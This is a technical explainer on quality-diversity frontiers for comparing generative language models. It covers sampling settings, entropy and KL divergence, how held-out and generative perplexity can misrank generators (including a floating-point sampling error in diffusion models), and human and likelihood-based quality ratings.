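# Quality-diversity frontiers for comparing generative language models

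## How language models produce text and the two ways they can fail

A quality-diversity frontier is a curve for comparing generative language models, the systems that write the text in chatbots and similar products. Each point shows how good a model's texts are, and how much they differ from one another, at one choice of sampling settings. Researchers trace the curve by varying those settings. They need a curve because a model can fail by producing bad text or by producing the same few texts repeatedly, and a setting that reduces one fault often makes the other worse. "Quality-diversity" also refers to a separate family of evolutionary search algorithms, which produce a collection of good and varied solutions to a problem.

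### From tokens to texts

A language model works on tokens: words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of some tens of thousands of entries. It assigns a probability to every possible sequence of tokens, so it amounts to a probability distribution over texts. Nobody could write that distribution out as a list. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the number of possible hundred-token texts at roughly $10^{470}$. Most models therefore hold the distribution indirectly. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each vocabulary entry as the next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

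$$Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} Q(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The software generates text from left to right, one token at a time. It draws the first token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, obtains new probabilities given the text so far, and repeats until it draws an end marker. Drawing from the unmodified probabilities is called pure (or ancestral) sampling, and it produces each text with the probability that the model assigns to it.

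Diffusion language models also define a distribution over texts, but they generate text by refining many positions at once over several steps. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) describes the main kinds. Masked diffusion starts from a row of blanks and fills in some of them at each step. Uniform-state diffusion, the kind behind Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, starts from random tokens and replaces them. Continuous diffusion starts from numerical noise, gradually cleans it up, then converts the result to tokens.

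Masked and uniform-state models can save time by filling several positions in one step, but they draw those tokens independently. Suppose a sentence has a two-token gap, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" would each be right half the time. Independent draws would produce "New Angeles" or "Los York" in half of the samples. The number of steps therefore affects quality, as the settings below do for left-to-right models.

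### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Pure sampling is prone to errors in long texts because every token keeps some probability, however unsuitable it is, and these small probabilities add up. In an illustration from Aboulalaâ, unsuitable tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, so the model is almost certain to draw at least one in 500 tokens. It then has to continue from the mistake.

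Searching for the most probable text can also produce poor results. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from the same year, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. Beam search, which extends several partial texts at once to look for the most probable continuation, began repeating the name of a Mexican university. Pure sampling went off topic, producing text about cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" and an unrelated remark about lunch.

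The most probable text is a poor example of human writing, and a biased coin shows why. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable run of 100 tosses is all heads, but that run occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts. An ordinary run has around ten tails. Human writing resembles the ordinary run because it regularly includes mildly surprising words.

Decoding settings, the choices made at sampling time, offer a range of compromises between these extremes. Temperature, written $T$, rescales the raw score $z_v$ that the model computes for each token $v$ before the scores become probabilities:

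$$Q_T(v)=\frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ is the same as raising each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that the total is one. At $T=1$ the probabilities don't change. Lower values favour the tokens that were already likely, and as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Higher values flatten the distribution towards one in which every token is equally likely.

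Truncation removes some tokens outright, which temperature never does. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. A good value of $k$ depends on the context. After "The capital of France is" there is one sensible continuation, so a $k$ of 50 lets in 49 poor ones, while after "The story begins with" the same $k$ may cut off good words. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p, or nucleus, sampling to solve this problem. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, so it keeps fewer tokens when the model's distribution is peaked and more when it is flat. Many systems apply temperature first and then truncate.

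All of these settings change the distribution that an evaluation measures. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, therefore treat a language model and its decoding algorithm as together defining one distribution over text. Here, *generator* means that pair. The same model at temperatures 0.7 and 1 counts as two generators, and a score applies to a generator rather than to the model. Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Generative Frontiers*, conclude that comparing models at one setting each may reflect the settings more than the models.

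Temperature can also have a less obvious effect than the formula suggests, because software applies it token by token. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two equally likely first tokens, A and B. Token A leads to two texts with probabilities 0.10 and 0.40, and token B leads to two texts with probability 0.25 each. Token-by-token temperature keeps A and B equally likely at any value, whereas applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole texts would raise the probability of A to 58%.

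Evaluators outside the provider cannot always change these settings. Aboulalaâ reports that several frontier models now reject non-default values, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record that version 1.0 of its Python software kit removed the temperature, top-p and top-k parameters. Where a provider fixes the settings, an evaluator can measure the model as supplied but cannot trace a curve by varying them.

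### Two failures in five outputs

Real distributions over texts are too large to inspect, so this example uses a task with only five possible outputs. A, B, C and D are acceptable texts, and X is nonsense that human writers produce once in a hundred attempts.

| Output | Human writers | Wide generator | Narrow generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
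| D | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0 |
| X (nonsense) | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0 |

The wide generator covers everything that people write, in roughly sensible proportions, but one output in ten is nonsense. The narrow generator never produces nonsense, but nine outputs in ten are the same text, and it never produces C or D, which make up 29% of human writing. Someone who saw a single sample from each would probably prefer the narrow generator and would have no way to notice its lack of variety. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, "I don't know" is a reasonable reply in conversation, but a chatbot that gives it on every turn is useless.

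Pillutla and colleagues call these Type I errors, where the generator puts high probability on text that people are unlikely to write, and Type II errors, where it cannot produce text that people plausibly would write. Perhaps surprisingly, a text stuck in a loop, like the beam search sample above, is a Type I error, because people do not write that way. Type II errors concern what is missing from the whole collection of samples, even if each sample is lively.

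Decoding settings change the output probabilities of both generators. If the wide generator is a model sampled at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.5 gives 0.40, 0.28, 0.18, 0.10 and 0.04, which is much closer to the human column, without any retraining. Raising it to 2 increases nonsense from 10% to 14%. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, find the same problem in real models, where a higher temperature also raises the probability of unacceptable tokens and so often fails to improve coverage of human text.

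The zeros in the narrow column are a sign of truncation, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities never yields an exact zero. With top-k at $k=2$, no temperature will give C a nonzero probability. A temperature of 2 only changes the probabilities of A and B to 0.75 and 0.25.

### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Three quantities measure these faults, all based on surprise, the negative logarithm of a probability. Surprise is small for likely outputs and large for unlikely ones, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Here $P$ is the reference distribution of human text and $Q$ is the generator's distribution.

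Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution at its own samples:

$$H(Q)=-\sum_x Q(x)\ln Q(x)$$

Entropy is zero for a generator that always gives the same output and reaches its maximum, 1.61 nats for five possible outputs, when all are equally likely. It measures only variety. The wide generator has higher entropy than the human writers, in part because it produces so much nonsense.

Cross-entropy takes the samples from one distribution and the probabilities from another:

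$$H(Q,P)=-\sum_x Q(x)\ln P(x)$$

$H(Q,P)$ measures how surprising the generator's outputs are by human standards. Lower is better, so the narrow generator scores better, at 0.95 nats against 1.72. A generator that wrote only A would do better still, at 0.92. Perplexity is based on the reverse quantity, $H(P,Q)$, which measures how surprising human text is under the generator's probabilities.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is cross-entropy minus entropy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it depends on the direction in which one takes it:

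$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=H(P,Q)-H(P)$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}=H(Q,P)-H(Q)$$

| In nats | Human writers | Wide generator | Narrow generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, $H(Q)$ | 1.31 | 1.54 | 0.33 |
| Cross-entropy, $H(Q,P)$ | 1.31 | 1.72 | 0.95 |
| KL from reference to generator, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$ | 0 | 0.10 | infinite |
| KL from generator to reference, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ | 0 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

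KL divergence from reference to generator is large when the generator lacks variety. The sum is weighted by how often people write each text, so a human text adds a lot to the total if the generator gives it almost no probability, and makes the total infinite if the generator gives it none. Nonsense increases the total only a little. For the wide generator, the X term is slightly negative, and X increases the total only by taking probability away from A and B.

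This direction matters because standard training minimises it. Aboulalaâ explains that the training objective forces a model to put some probability on everything in its corpus but has no term that forbids spreading probability further. In *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, Huszár (2015) had already blamed this objective for making models overgeneralise and produce samples unlike any real data.

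The divergence can be far too strict as a score for finished generators, though. If top-k sampling with $k=4$ removes X from the wide generator, most readers would call the result an improvement, but the divergence becomes infinite because people write X once in a hundred times. *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022) describes this problem for top-k and nucleus sampling in general.

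KL from generator to reference is large when the generator produces implausible text, because the sum is weighted by the generator's own probabilities. For the wide generator, the X term alone contributes 0.23 nats, which is more than the total because other terms are negative. The "New Angeles" problem in diffusion models is an example of this failure. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that independent draws can make this divergence very large while the KL from reference to generator stays small.

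Omissions, however, raise the score only slightly in this direction. A generator that dropped D and X and kept A, B and C in human proportions would score 0.11 nats, compared with infinity in the other direction.

This second direction also takes variety into account. The narrow generator scores worse on it than the wide one because it produces A more than twice as often as people do. Huszár derived this direction by assuming that a reader judges a sample by how surprising it is, and that the reader's expectations match the real distribution of human text. The best generator would then minimise the cross-entropy $H(Q,P)$ by repeating the single most likely text forever. To prevent this, he also rewarded entropy, and cross-entropy minus entropy is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. The cross-entropy term represents quality and the entropy term represents diversity. His assumption about readers is open to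 doubt, because the most probable texts read badly in the experiment by Holtzman and colleagues. However, those texts were the most probable under a model, not under the true human distribution, which nobody can compute.

### When variety matters

The importance of diversity depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues write the goal as quality plus $\lambda$ times entropy, where $\lambda$ is large for storytelling and open-ended dialogue and small, possibly zero, for translation and summarisation. Diversity also matters in brainstorming, where a tenth suggestion that repeats the first adds nothing, and in synthetic data, where a model trained on a narrow generator's output would never see the kinds of text that generator leaves out.

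In translation, the source text settles most of what the output should contain. Varied translations are welcome, but not if they introduce errors. *Triple-to-Text* (2019) applies the same reasoning to turning database facts into sentences. It trains its system with the divergence from generator to reference because dull phrasing is tolerable in that task, while a missing fact usually is not. Verine and colleagues also put correctness ahead of variety in code generation, since a program has to run. Some tasks fall in between, such as the dialogue with a practical goal that Holtzman and colleagues mention. In a booking, for example, the facts allow little freedom but the wording allows a fair amount.

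## Why perplexity can rank generators wrongly

Researchers use "perplexity" for two scores. Held-out perplexity measures how well a model predicts unseen human text. Generative perplexity measures how well a second model predicts the first model's output. The formulas look almost the same, but the scores have different weaknesses, and either can rank a worse generator above a better one.

### Held-out perplexity

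To compute held-out perplexity, an evaluator takes human texts from outside the training data and adds up the negative log-probabilities that the model gives to their tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens and taking the exponential gives the score:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(\frac{-\sum_x \ln Q(x)}{\sum_x n_x}\right)$$

Here $n_x$ is the number of tokens in text $x$. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A left-to-right model outputs every probability in the sum, so the calculation is exact and takes little compute. Two scores are comparable only if the evaluators used the same corpus, tokens, text boundaries and scoring rules. *Open CDLM* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses this requirement in its benchmark for continuous diffusion models.

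If those conditions hold, the comparison has a clear meaning. For texts of $n$ tokens, the logarithm of held-out perplexity estimates

$$\frac{1}{n}H(P,Q)=\frac{1}{n}\big[H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\big]$$

The entropy of human text, $H(P)$, is the same for every model, so a lower score means a smaller KL divergence from reference to generator. The score also determines how far the model could losslessly compress the corpus. Pynadath and colleagues note that held-out perplexity is also a useful guide to how well large models will perform after further training.

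Like the divergence in the previous section, held-out perplexity penalizes omissions heavily but nonsense only lightly. Evaluators also usually compute it from the unmodified model, so it does not reflect the temperature or truncation used to produce the samples. Accounting for top-k or top-p truncation would often make perplexity infinite, as it does the divergence.

### A good score with bad samples

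Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe an extreme case of this leniency. They were writing about images, but the argument works for text. Take a good language model and a source of random tokens. Before each text, a biased coin decides which of them will write it: the good model 1% of the time and the random source 99% of the time. The probability that this mixture gives to a text is

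$$Q_{\text{mix}}(x)=0.01\,Q_{\text{good}}(x)+0.99\,Q_{\text{noise}}(x)\;\ge\;0.01\,Q_{\text{good}}(x)$$

and taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\ln Q_{\text{mix}}(x)\;\le\;-\ln Q_{\text{good}}(x)+\ln 100$$

The mixture therefore loses at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats, per text, regardless of length. For a text of 1,024 tokens, that is at most 0.0045 nats per token. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) reports a perplexity of 17.54 for a small left-to-right model on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Mixing that model with 99% noise would raise its perplexity to at most 17.62. The best diffusion model in the same comparison has a perplexity of 19.73, so the mixture would still rank ahead, although 99 of every 100 texts the mixture produced would be random tokens.

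The argument depends on the texts being long. With ten tokens per text, the loss could reach 0.46 nats per token, which would raise perplexity by 58%.

The loss is so small because the mixture has to infer the source only once per text. After the first few tokens of a human text, the random source is very unlikely, and the mixture's predictions become almost identical to those of the good model. Theis and colleagues point out that such a mixture could therefore still do well at classifying images or filling in missing parts. By the same reasoning, it would continue a human-written prompt sensibly and fail only when it has to write a text from scratch.

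A model can also produce good samples and have poor perplexity. A lookup table that returns a random training text produces perfect samples, but it gives zero probability to any new text, so its held-out perplexity is infinite. If this table replaced the random source in the mixture, at least 99% of the samples would look human, and the perplexity would again rise by no more than 4.6 nats per text.

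These models, which nobody would build for use, prove that held-out perplexity cannot guarantee good or bad samples. They do not prove that perplexity and sample quality are unrelated in ordinary models. Theis and colleagues mention a 2013 experiment in which image models with better likelihoods were also better at fooling human observers. However, all the models in that experiment had the same training objective, and the images were small patches.

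### Why diffusion models report only bounds

For most diffusion models, evaluators cannot compute held-out perplexity exactly. A masked diffusion model can produce the same text by filling in the blanks in many different orders, and the probability of the text is an average over all of them. A text of 1,024 tokens has roughly $10^{2640}$ possible orders even if the model fills in one token at a time.

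Researchers instead sample some orders and average the logarithms of the probabilities. This gives the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, which is never higher than the true log-likelihood. Suppose a text has only two possible orders, and its probability is 0.08 under one and 0.02 under the other. The true probability is the average, 0.05, so the surprise is 3.00 nats. Averaging the two surprises gives 3.22 nats, as if the probability were 0.04. If the probability were 0.05 under both orders, both calculations would give 3.00 nats. Two models can therefore have the same likelihood but different scores.

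A reported perplexity for a diffusion model is an upper limit, and how far it is above the true value is usually unknown. Jiang and colleagues prove that the order of two such limits does not determine the order of the true values. They construct two pairs of models with the same two reported scores, where the model with the better score is truly better in one pair and worse in the other. They also show that if a diffusion model's upper limit is below the exact score of a left-to-right model, the diffusion model must be better at predicting the corpus. If the limit is higher, either model could be better.

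The same model can get different perplexity scores under different bounds. *Efficient Perplexity Bound and Ratio Matching in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports scores of 117.00 and 115.97 for one trained model on the same newspaper text, using two different bounds. That difference is small, but Turok and colleagues found larger ones by scoring text without a bound. They noticed that the usual bound assumes the model fills in blanks in random order, whereas most large masked models follow a fixed rule, such as filling in the position with the most confident prediction first. With a fixed rule, only one order can produce a given text, so an evaluator can replay that order, reveal the true tokens instead of sampling them, and add up their log-probabilities.

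Using exact likelihoods reduced the perplexity of MDLM, a widely used masked diffusion model, from 22.98 to 21.86 on OpenWebText. It changed estimates of training compute much more. Earlier work had found that masked models need about 16 times as much compute as left-to-right models to reach the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity). Turok and colleagues used exact likelihoods on the same trained models and estimated about 9 times. Loss falls slowly as training compute grows, so a small correction to the loss corresponds to a large amount of compute. Their method does not cover models that revise tokens after filling them in, such as uniform-state diffusion models.

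Some of the disadvantage is real. *TUBE* (Ivanov, Kholkin and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound on likelihood to complement the ELBO, which is a lower bound. It tests models that write text block by block and fill in each block in random order. Even at the upper bound, these models predicted human text less well than the left-to-right baseline. But *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) reports upper bounds on OpenWebText perplexity that can fall below the perplexity of a matched left-to-right model. An upper bound on perplexity can settle the comparison only in this case, and only if it is computed accurately. Jiang and colleagues warn that numerical and sampling errors can push a computed bound below the true value.

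### Comparing families of diffusion models

Models of the same family share the same form of bound, so their scores should be easier to compare. Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) tested how far this holds in *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They trained three kinds of diffusion model and a left-to-right baseline on the same data, at five levels of computation. The diffusion models were MDLM (masked), Duo (uniform-state) and Eso-LM (a hybrid of masked and left-to-right generation). The researchers then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter version of each, fine-tuned it on mathematics, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

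| Model | Computation needed to match the left-to-right loss | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1× | 62.9% |
| MDLM (masked) | 14× | 58.8% |
| Duo (uniform-state) | 23× | 65.8% |
| Eso-LM (hybrid) | 32× | 33.4% |

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that perplexity is informative within a family but can mislead across families. Duo needs more computation than MDLM to reach a given loss, yet it answered more of the 1,319 test questions correctly. On a test of that size, its 7-point lead over MDLM is too large to be chance, although its 3-point lead over the left-to-right model could be. Perplexity was still somewhat informative across families, since the model with the worst scaling also had by far the worst accuracy.

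Speed also changed the ranking. Held-out perplexity doesn't reflect Duo's ability to produce acceptable text in few steps or Eso-LM's ability to reuse earlier calculations. The left-to-right model gave the best samples at speeds below 200 tokens per second. Duo was best from 200 to 400 and above 600, and Eso-LM was best from 400 to 600. This result is weaker evidence than the mathematics test because Sahoo and colleagues measured sample quality by generative perplexity. Duo's samples were slightly less varied than the others, which tends to improve that score.

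The computation figures also depend on bounds. The figure for MDLM would probably fall if recalculated with exact likelihoods, as the figures did for the models Turok and colleagues examined. Nobody knows how much the other two would change. Such figures can influence what researchers work on. In 2023, Gulrajani and Hashimoto estimated that a continuous diffusion model needed 64 times as much computation as a left-to-right one. *Continuous diffusion language models* suggests, speculatively, that the estimate helped turn researchers away from continuous diffusion for several years.

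### Generative perplexity

Generative perplexity avoids the problem of unknown likelihoods because it needs only samples from the generator. It reverses the roles in held-out perplexity. The generator supplies the texts, and a fixed scorer, often GPT-2 Large, supplies the probabilities. If $R$ is the scorer's distribution and each text has $n$ tokens, then

$$\mathrm{GenPPL}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}H(Q,R)\right),\qquad H(Q,R)=H(Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R)$$

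The two scores behave differently because their entropy terms differ. Held-out perplexity contains $H(P)$, which depends only on the human corpus and is the same for every model, while generative perplexity contains $H(Q)$, which measures how varied the generator's texts are. Generative perplexity can therefore improve because the generator has moved closer to the scorer or because its texts have become less varied, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

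The five-output example from the previous section shows the effect. We assume the scorer is perfect, so $R$ is the human distribution, and count each output as one token. The last column adds a generator that always produces text A.

| | Human writers | Wide generator | Narrow generator | Only A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative perplexity | 3.71 | 5.58 | 2.57 | 2.50 |
| Entropy, $H(Q)$, in nats | 1.31 | 1.54 | 0.33 | 0 |
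| KL from generator to reference, in nats | 0 | 0.175 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Held-out perplexity | 3.71 | 4.11 | infinite | infinite |

Lower perplexity is supposed to be better, but the generator that only produces A has the lowest generative perplexity even though its output diverges most from human text. The narrow generator also scores better than the human writers. The wide generator is much closer to human text than either of these generators but has the worst generative perplexity. Held-out perplexity ranks the wide generator ahead of both.

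### The best score comes from repeating one text

The last column is an example of a general result. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, give a short proof. Let $x^*$ be the text to which the scorer gives the highest probability. Every text $x$ is at least as surprising to the scorer as $x^*$, so

$$H(Q,R)=\sum_x Q(x)\big[-\ln R(x)\big]\;\ge\;-\ln R(x^*)$$

The left side is an average over the generator's texts, so it cannot be lower than the smallest value any text can have. The two sides are equal only if the generator produces only $x^*$ or other texts that are equally probable under the scorer. A generator that always outputs $x^*$, the scorer's most probable text, therefore gets the best possible generative perplexity. A generator that reproduced the scorer's distribution perfectly would get $H(R)$, which is worse unless the scorer assigns all texts the same probability.

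Partial collapse also lowers the cross-entropy, in proportion to the fraction of a perfect generator's outputs that $x^*$ replaces. In the example, replacing half of the human outputs with A would improve the score from 3.71 to 3.05.

Collapse has the same effect on real text. Jiang and colleagues chose one passage from OpenWebText and copied it 512 times. Under GPT-2 Large, the copies had a generative perplexity of 6.43, compared with 15.14 for 512 different human texts. They picked the passage for its low score, so the result shows that a collapsed generator can score better than varied human text, but not how often trained models collapse. Franca and Tong obtained similarly good scores from samplers that involve no training.

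Small changes in entropy can alter a ranking. Pynadath and colleagues point out that if entropy falls by $\delta$ nats per token and the divergence from the scorer per token stays the same, generative perplexity falls by a factor of $e^{\delta}$. A drop of 0.1 nats therefore improves the score by about 10% without bringing the generator closer to the scorer. In their comparison of three diffusion models, changing the temperatures between 0.875 and 1 reversed the order, and no setting produced obviously degenerate text.

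Turok and colleagues compared both kinds of perplexity with the judgements of another language model, Claude Sonnet 5. They generated text from each of two diffusion models using several rules for choosing which blanks to fill, and the judge compared the results in pairs without knowing which rule had produced which text. Exact held-out perplexity agreed with the judge in all 14 pairs where it had a clear preference, while generative perplexity agreed in only 8. All six disagreements came from the smaller model, which has 110 million parameters to the other's 8 billion. When the smaller model filled in several blanks at a time from left to right, it produced the most repetitive text, which had the best generative perplexity but did worst in the judge's comparisons.

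As Theis and colleagues argue, held-out perplexity can fail badly on a model built to exploit it, but it was a reliable guide in this experiment, where the only difference was how one model filled in its blanks. The judge compared single texts, though, so the experiment could not show whether either score detects a lack of variety across many samples.

Franca and Tong explain why estimating the generator's entropy and subtracting it does not isolate the divergence in practice. A benchmark might collect 1,024 samples of 1,024 tokens each, and unless the generator has collapsed, almost all of them will be different. The simplest estimate of entropy is then about $\ln 1024$, or 6.9 nats, whether the generator can produce a billion texts or vastly more. Better estimates require assumptions about the structure of the text. Even a perfect correction would leave $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|R)$, which only slightly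 penalizes a generator for leaving out kinds of text that people write.

### A numerical error that improved the score

In 2023 and 2024, several papers reported that masked diffusion models could beat left-to-right models on generative perplexity if they used enough sampling steps. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, traced this apparent success to a numerical error. They found that the score kept improving with more steps and fell below 15 at 50,000 steps, which is better than human text usually scores. But the generated text was poor, and one sample consisted largely of the word "lane".

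The error was in the software that turns probabilities into a random choice. It used a standard method called the Gumbel-max trick. For each option $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the software draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and computes

$$g_i=-\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

It then picks the option with the largest value of $\ln\pi_i+g_i$. With exact arithmetic, each option wins with probability $\pi_i$. An unlikely option has a very negative $\ln\pi_i$, so it can win only if $g_i$ is large, which requires $u_i$ to be extremely close to 1. The largest 32-bit number below 1 is $1-2^{-24}$, which limits $g_i$ to 16.64, too low for such an option to win. With 64-bit numbers the limit is 36.74.

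A limit of 16.64 makes little difference when a model draws one token for one position, as left-to-right models do. Masked diffusion is more vulnerable because each draw includes the option of leaving a blank unfilled, which is the usual outcome at any given step. In a run of 10,000 steps, that option has a probability of 0.9999 at the first step, and all the tokens in the vocabulary share the remaining 0.0001.

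Zheng and colleagues derived a formula for the distorted probabilities. At that first step, a token to which the model gives a 10% probability loses less than 1% of its chance of being drawn. A token at 1% loses about 6%, a token at 0.1% loses about 45%, and a token at 0.01% loses more than 99%. The error acts much like a lower temperature because it makes rare tokens rarer and leaves common ones almost unchanged. Adding steps strengthens the effect by making every token's share of each draw smaller. The error also makes the software fill in some blanks earlier than others, which reduces variety further.

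To confirm the cause, Zheng and colleagues generated text with 32-bit numbers, with 64-bit numbers, and with 64-bit numbers that they cut off at the 32-bit limit. Entropy here is unigram entropy, which measures the variety of tokens within each sample.

| Numbers used for sampling | Unigram entropy | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 32-bit | 5.17 | 31.24 |
| Full 64-bit | 5.66 | 126.11 |
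| 64-bit, cut off at the 32-bit limit | 5.12 | 28.64 |

The test used only eight texts per version, but the differences are very large, and restoring the limit alone brought back the misleadingly good score. Entropy fell by only about half a nat, which a reader could easily have overlooked. Held-out perplexity did not change, because computing it does not involve sampling tokens.

In larger tests with the error corrected, masked models had a generative perplexity of around 100, compared with less than 40 for left-to-right models of the same design. The entropy of the masked models' samples was back to normal, so a difference in variety no longer explained the gap. Franca and Tong found a similar gap in 2026, with scores of 110.5 for MDLM and 35.3 for a left-to-right baseline.

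Other researchers soon changed their methods. *Unifying Autoregressive and Diffusion-Based Sequence Generation* (2025) reports both the flawed and corrected scores for earlier models. By 2026, 64-bit sampling was common in papers on diffusion models, including *Beyond Masks* (2026), *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026) and the scaling study by Sahoo and colleagues.

Higher precision removes this error, but repetitive text can still score well. *Generalized Interpolating Discrete Diffusion* (2025) reports the same effect when low-probability tokens are removed deliberately. Removing tokens below a chosen probability made generative perplexity suspiciously low and the samples repetitive. *Block Diffusion* (2025) uses the 64-bit correction and also discards and regenerates samples with very low entropy, because keeping them would improve the reported score. This prevents the worst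 distortion, but the score then describes only the filtered samples.

NVIDIA recommends plotting generative perplexity against entropy instead of reporting perplexity alone. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) takes the simpler precaution of raising its own model's temperature until its samples' entropy is close to that of the diffusion models it is compared with.

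## Choosing a measure of quality

The quality axis of a frontier needs one number for each generator. The usual method is to score texts one at a time and average the scores over a sample. Zhang and colleagues define quality in this way:

$$\text{Quality}(Q)=\sum_x Q(x)\,s(x)$$

The score $s(x)$ of a text $x$ can be the rating that a person would give it. It can also come from a language model, from a comparison with existing text, or from a program that checks answers. These options differ greatly in cost, and each misses some kinds of bad text.

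### Human ratings

Researchers usually check other measures against human ratings, but the ratings are noisy. Zhang and colleagues had to take several precautions to get repeatable results. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, read the first 20 words of a news article and five continuations of 30 tokens each. They labelled each continuation "High Quality", "Decent", "Passable", "Bad" or "Terrible". Even with instructions and examples, some workers misunderstood the labels and others gave the same answer every time, so the researchers set a qualification test of five continuations and admitted only workers whose labels were all correct or nearly correct. According to the appendix, 136 of 550 workers passed, but the main text gives the pool as 146.

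Qualified workers still disagreed about labels, but they agreed more often about which of two continuations was better. The researchers therefore turned each set of five labels into ten comparisons, scoring the better text +1, the worse −1 and ties 0. Only the order within a set counts, so a strict rater and a lenient one can give the same result. However, the conversion adds no evidence. The study's 38,000 paired ratings come from fewer than 10,000 labels and count every comparison twice, once in each direction.

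To test whether the results were repeatable, the researchers posted the same 150 tasks at midnight and at noon, to two separate groups of workers. Both groups preferred the same decoding methods. Individual raters agreed much less. When five people rated each task, Fleiss' kappa was 0.196, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single rating is therefore weak evidence, but an average over many can be reliable. For example, if two raters' scores correlate at 0.2, the averages of two groups of 25 such raters should correlate at about 0.86.

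The question raters are asked also affects the result. In *Comparison of Diverse Decoding Methods from Conditional Language Models*, Ippolito, Kriz and colleagues (2019) asked people three yes-or-no questions about replies in a dialogue. Raters found 95% of beam search replies fluent, compared with 76% of replies sampled at temperature 0.7 and 80% of human replies. But they found only 34% of beam search replies interesting, compared with 39% of the sampled replies and 64% of the human ones. Beam search would therefore score higher than human writing if quality meant fluency, but far lower if it meant how interesting the replies are.

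The choice of raters also affects the result. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from creative writing programmes and 516 general readers to compare human and AI passages without knowing which was which. When the AI models worked only from a prompt, the trained writers preferred the human passages by odds of almost eight to one, while general readers preferred the AI passages by odds of 1.8 to one. Agreement on writing quality, measured by kappa, was 0.41 among the writers and 0.08 among the general readers. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), lay judges mostly explained their preferences in such comparisons by mentioning flow and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax.

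Ratings of this kind are expensive. Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid $75 for ten comparisons of writing quality. At that rate, comparing two models at ten settings each, with 100 texts per setting and three ratings per text, would cost $45,000.

### The likelihood trap

A scorer's likelihood, the basis of generative perplexity, takes almost no computation. It is a good measure of quality only if people prefer more probable text. Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They selected 100 continuations that covered a wide range of probabilities under the model, and 146 crowdworkers rated them on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell. The researchers called this the likelihood trap.

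Three continuations of a complaint about a company's phone menu show the pattern. The last column gives perplexity, computed from log-probability assuming 30 tokens per text.

| Continuation | Log-probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments of names and random letters | −229 | 2,070 |
| A sensible continuation of the complaint | −86 | 18 |
| The opening sentence again, almost word for word | −23 | 2.2 |

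The turning point of −58 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. Fewer than 0.5% of pure samples were more probable than this, so an evaluator who used only pure sampling would rarely see the trap. Beam search and very low temperatures favour such highly probable text. On a curve made by varying the decoding settings, likelihood is therefore most misleading at the end where it gives the highest quality scores.

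Equally probable texts also differed in perceived quality. In a second experiment, raters compared pure samples with samples drawn at temperature 0.7, matched for log-probability under the model. They clearly preferred the lower-temperature samples.

Other evaluators cannot reuse the turning point as a constant, because each point on the published curve averages only five texts, all short news continuations from one model. The range of likely log-probabilities also varied by prompt, so a cut-off at −58 removed almost no samples for some prompts and nearly half for others.

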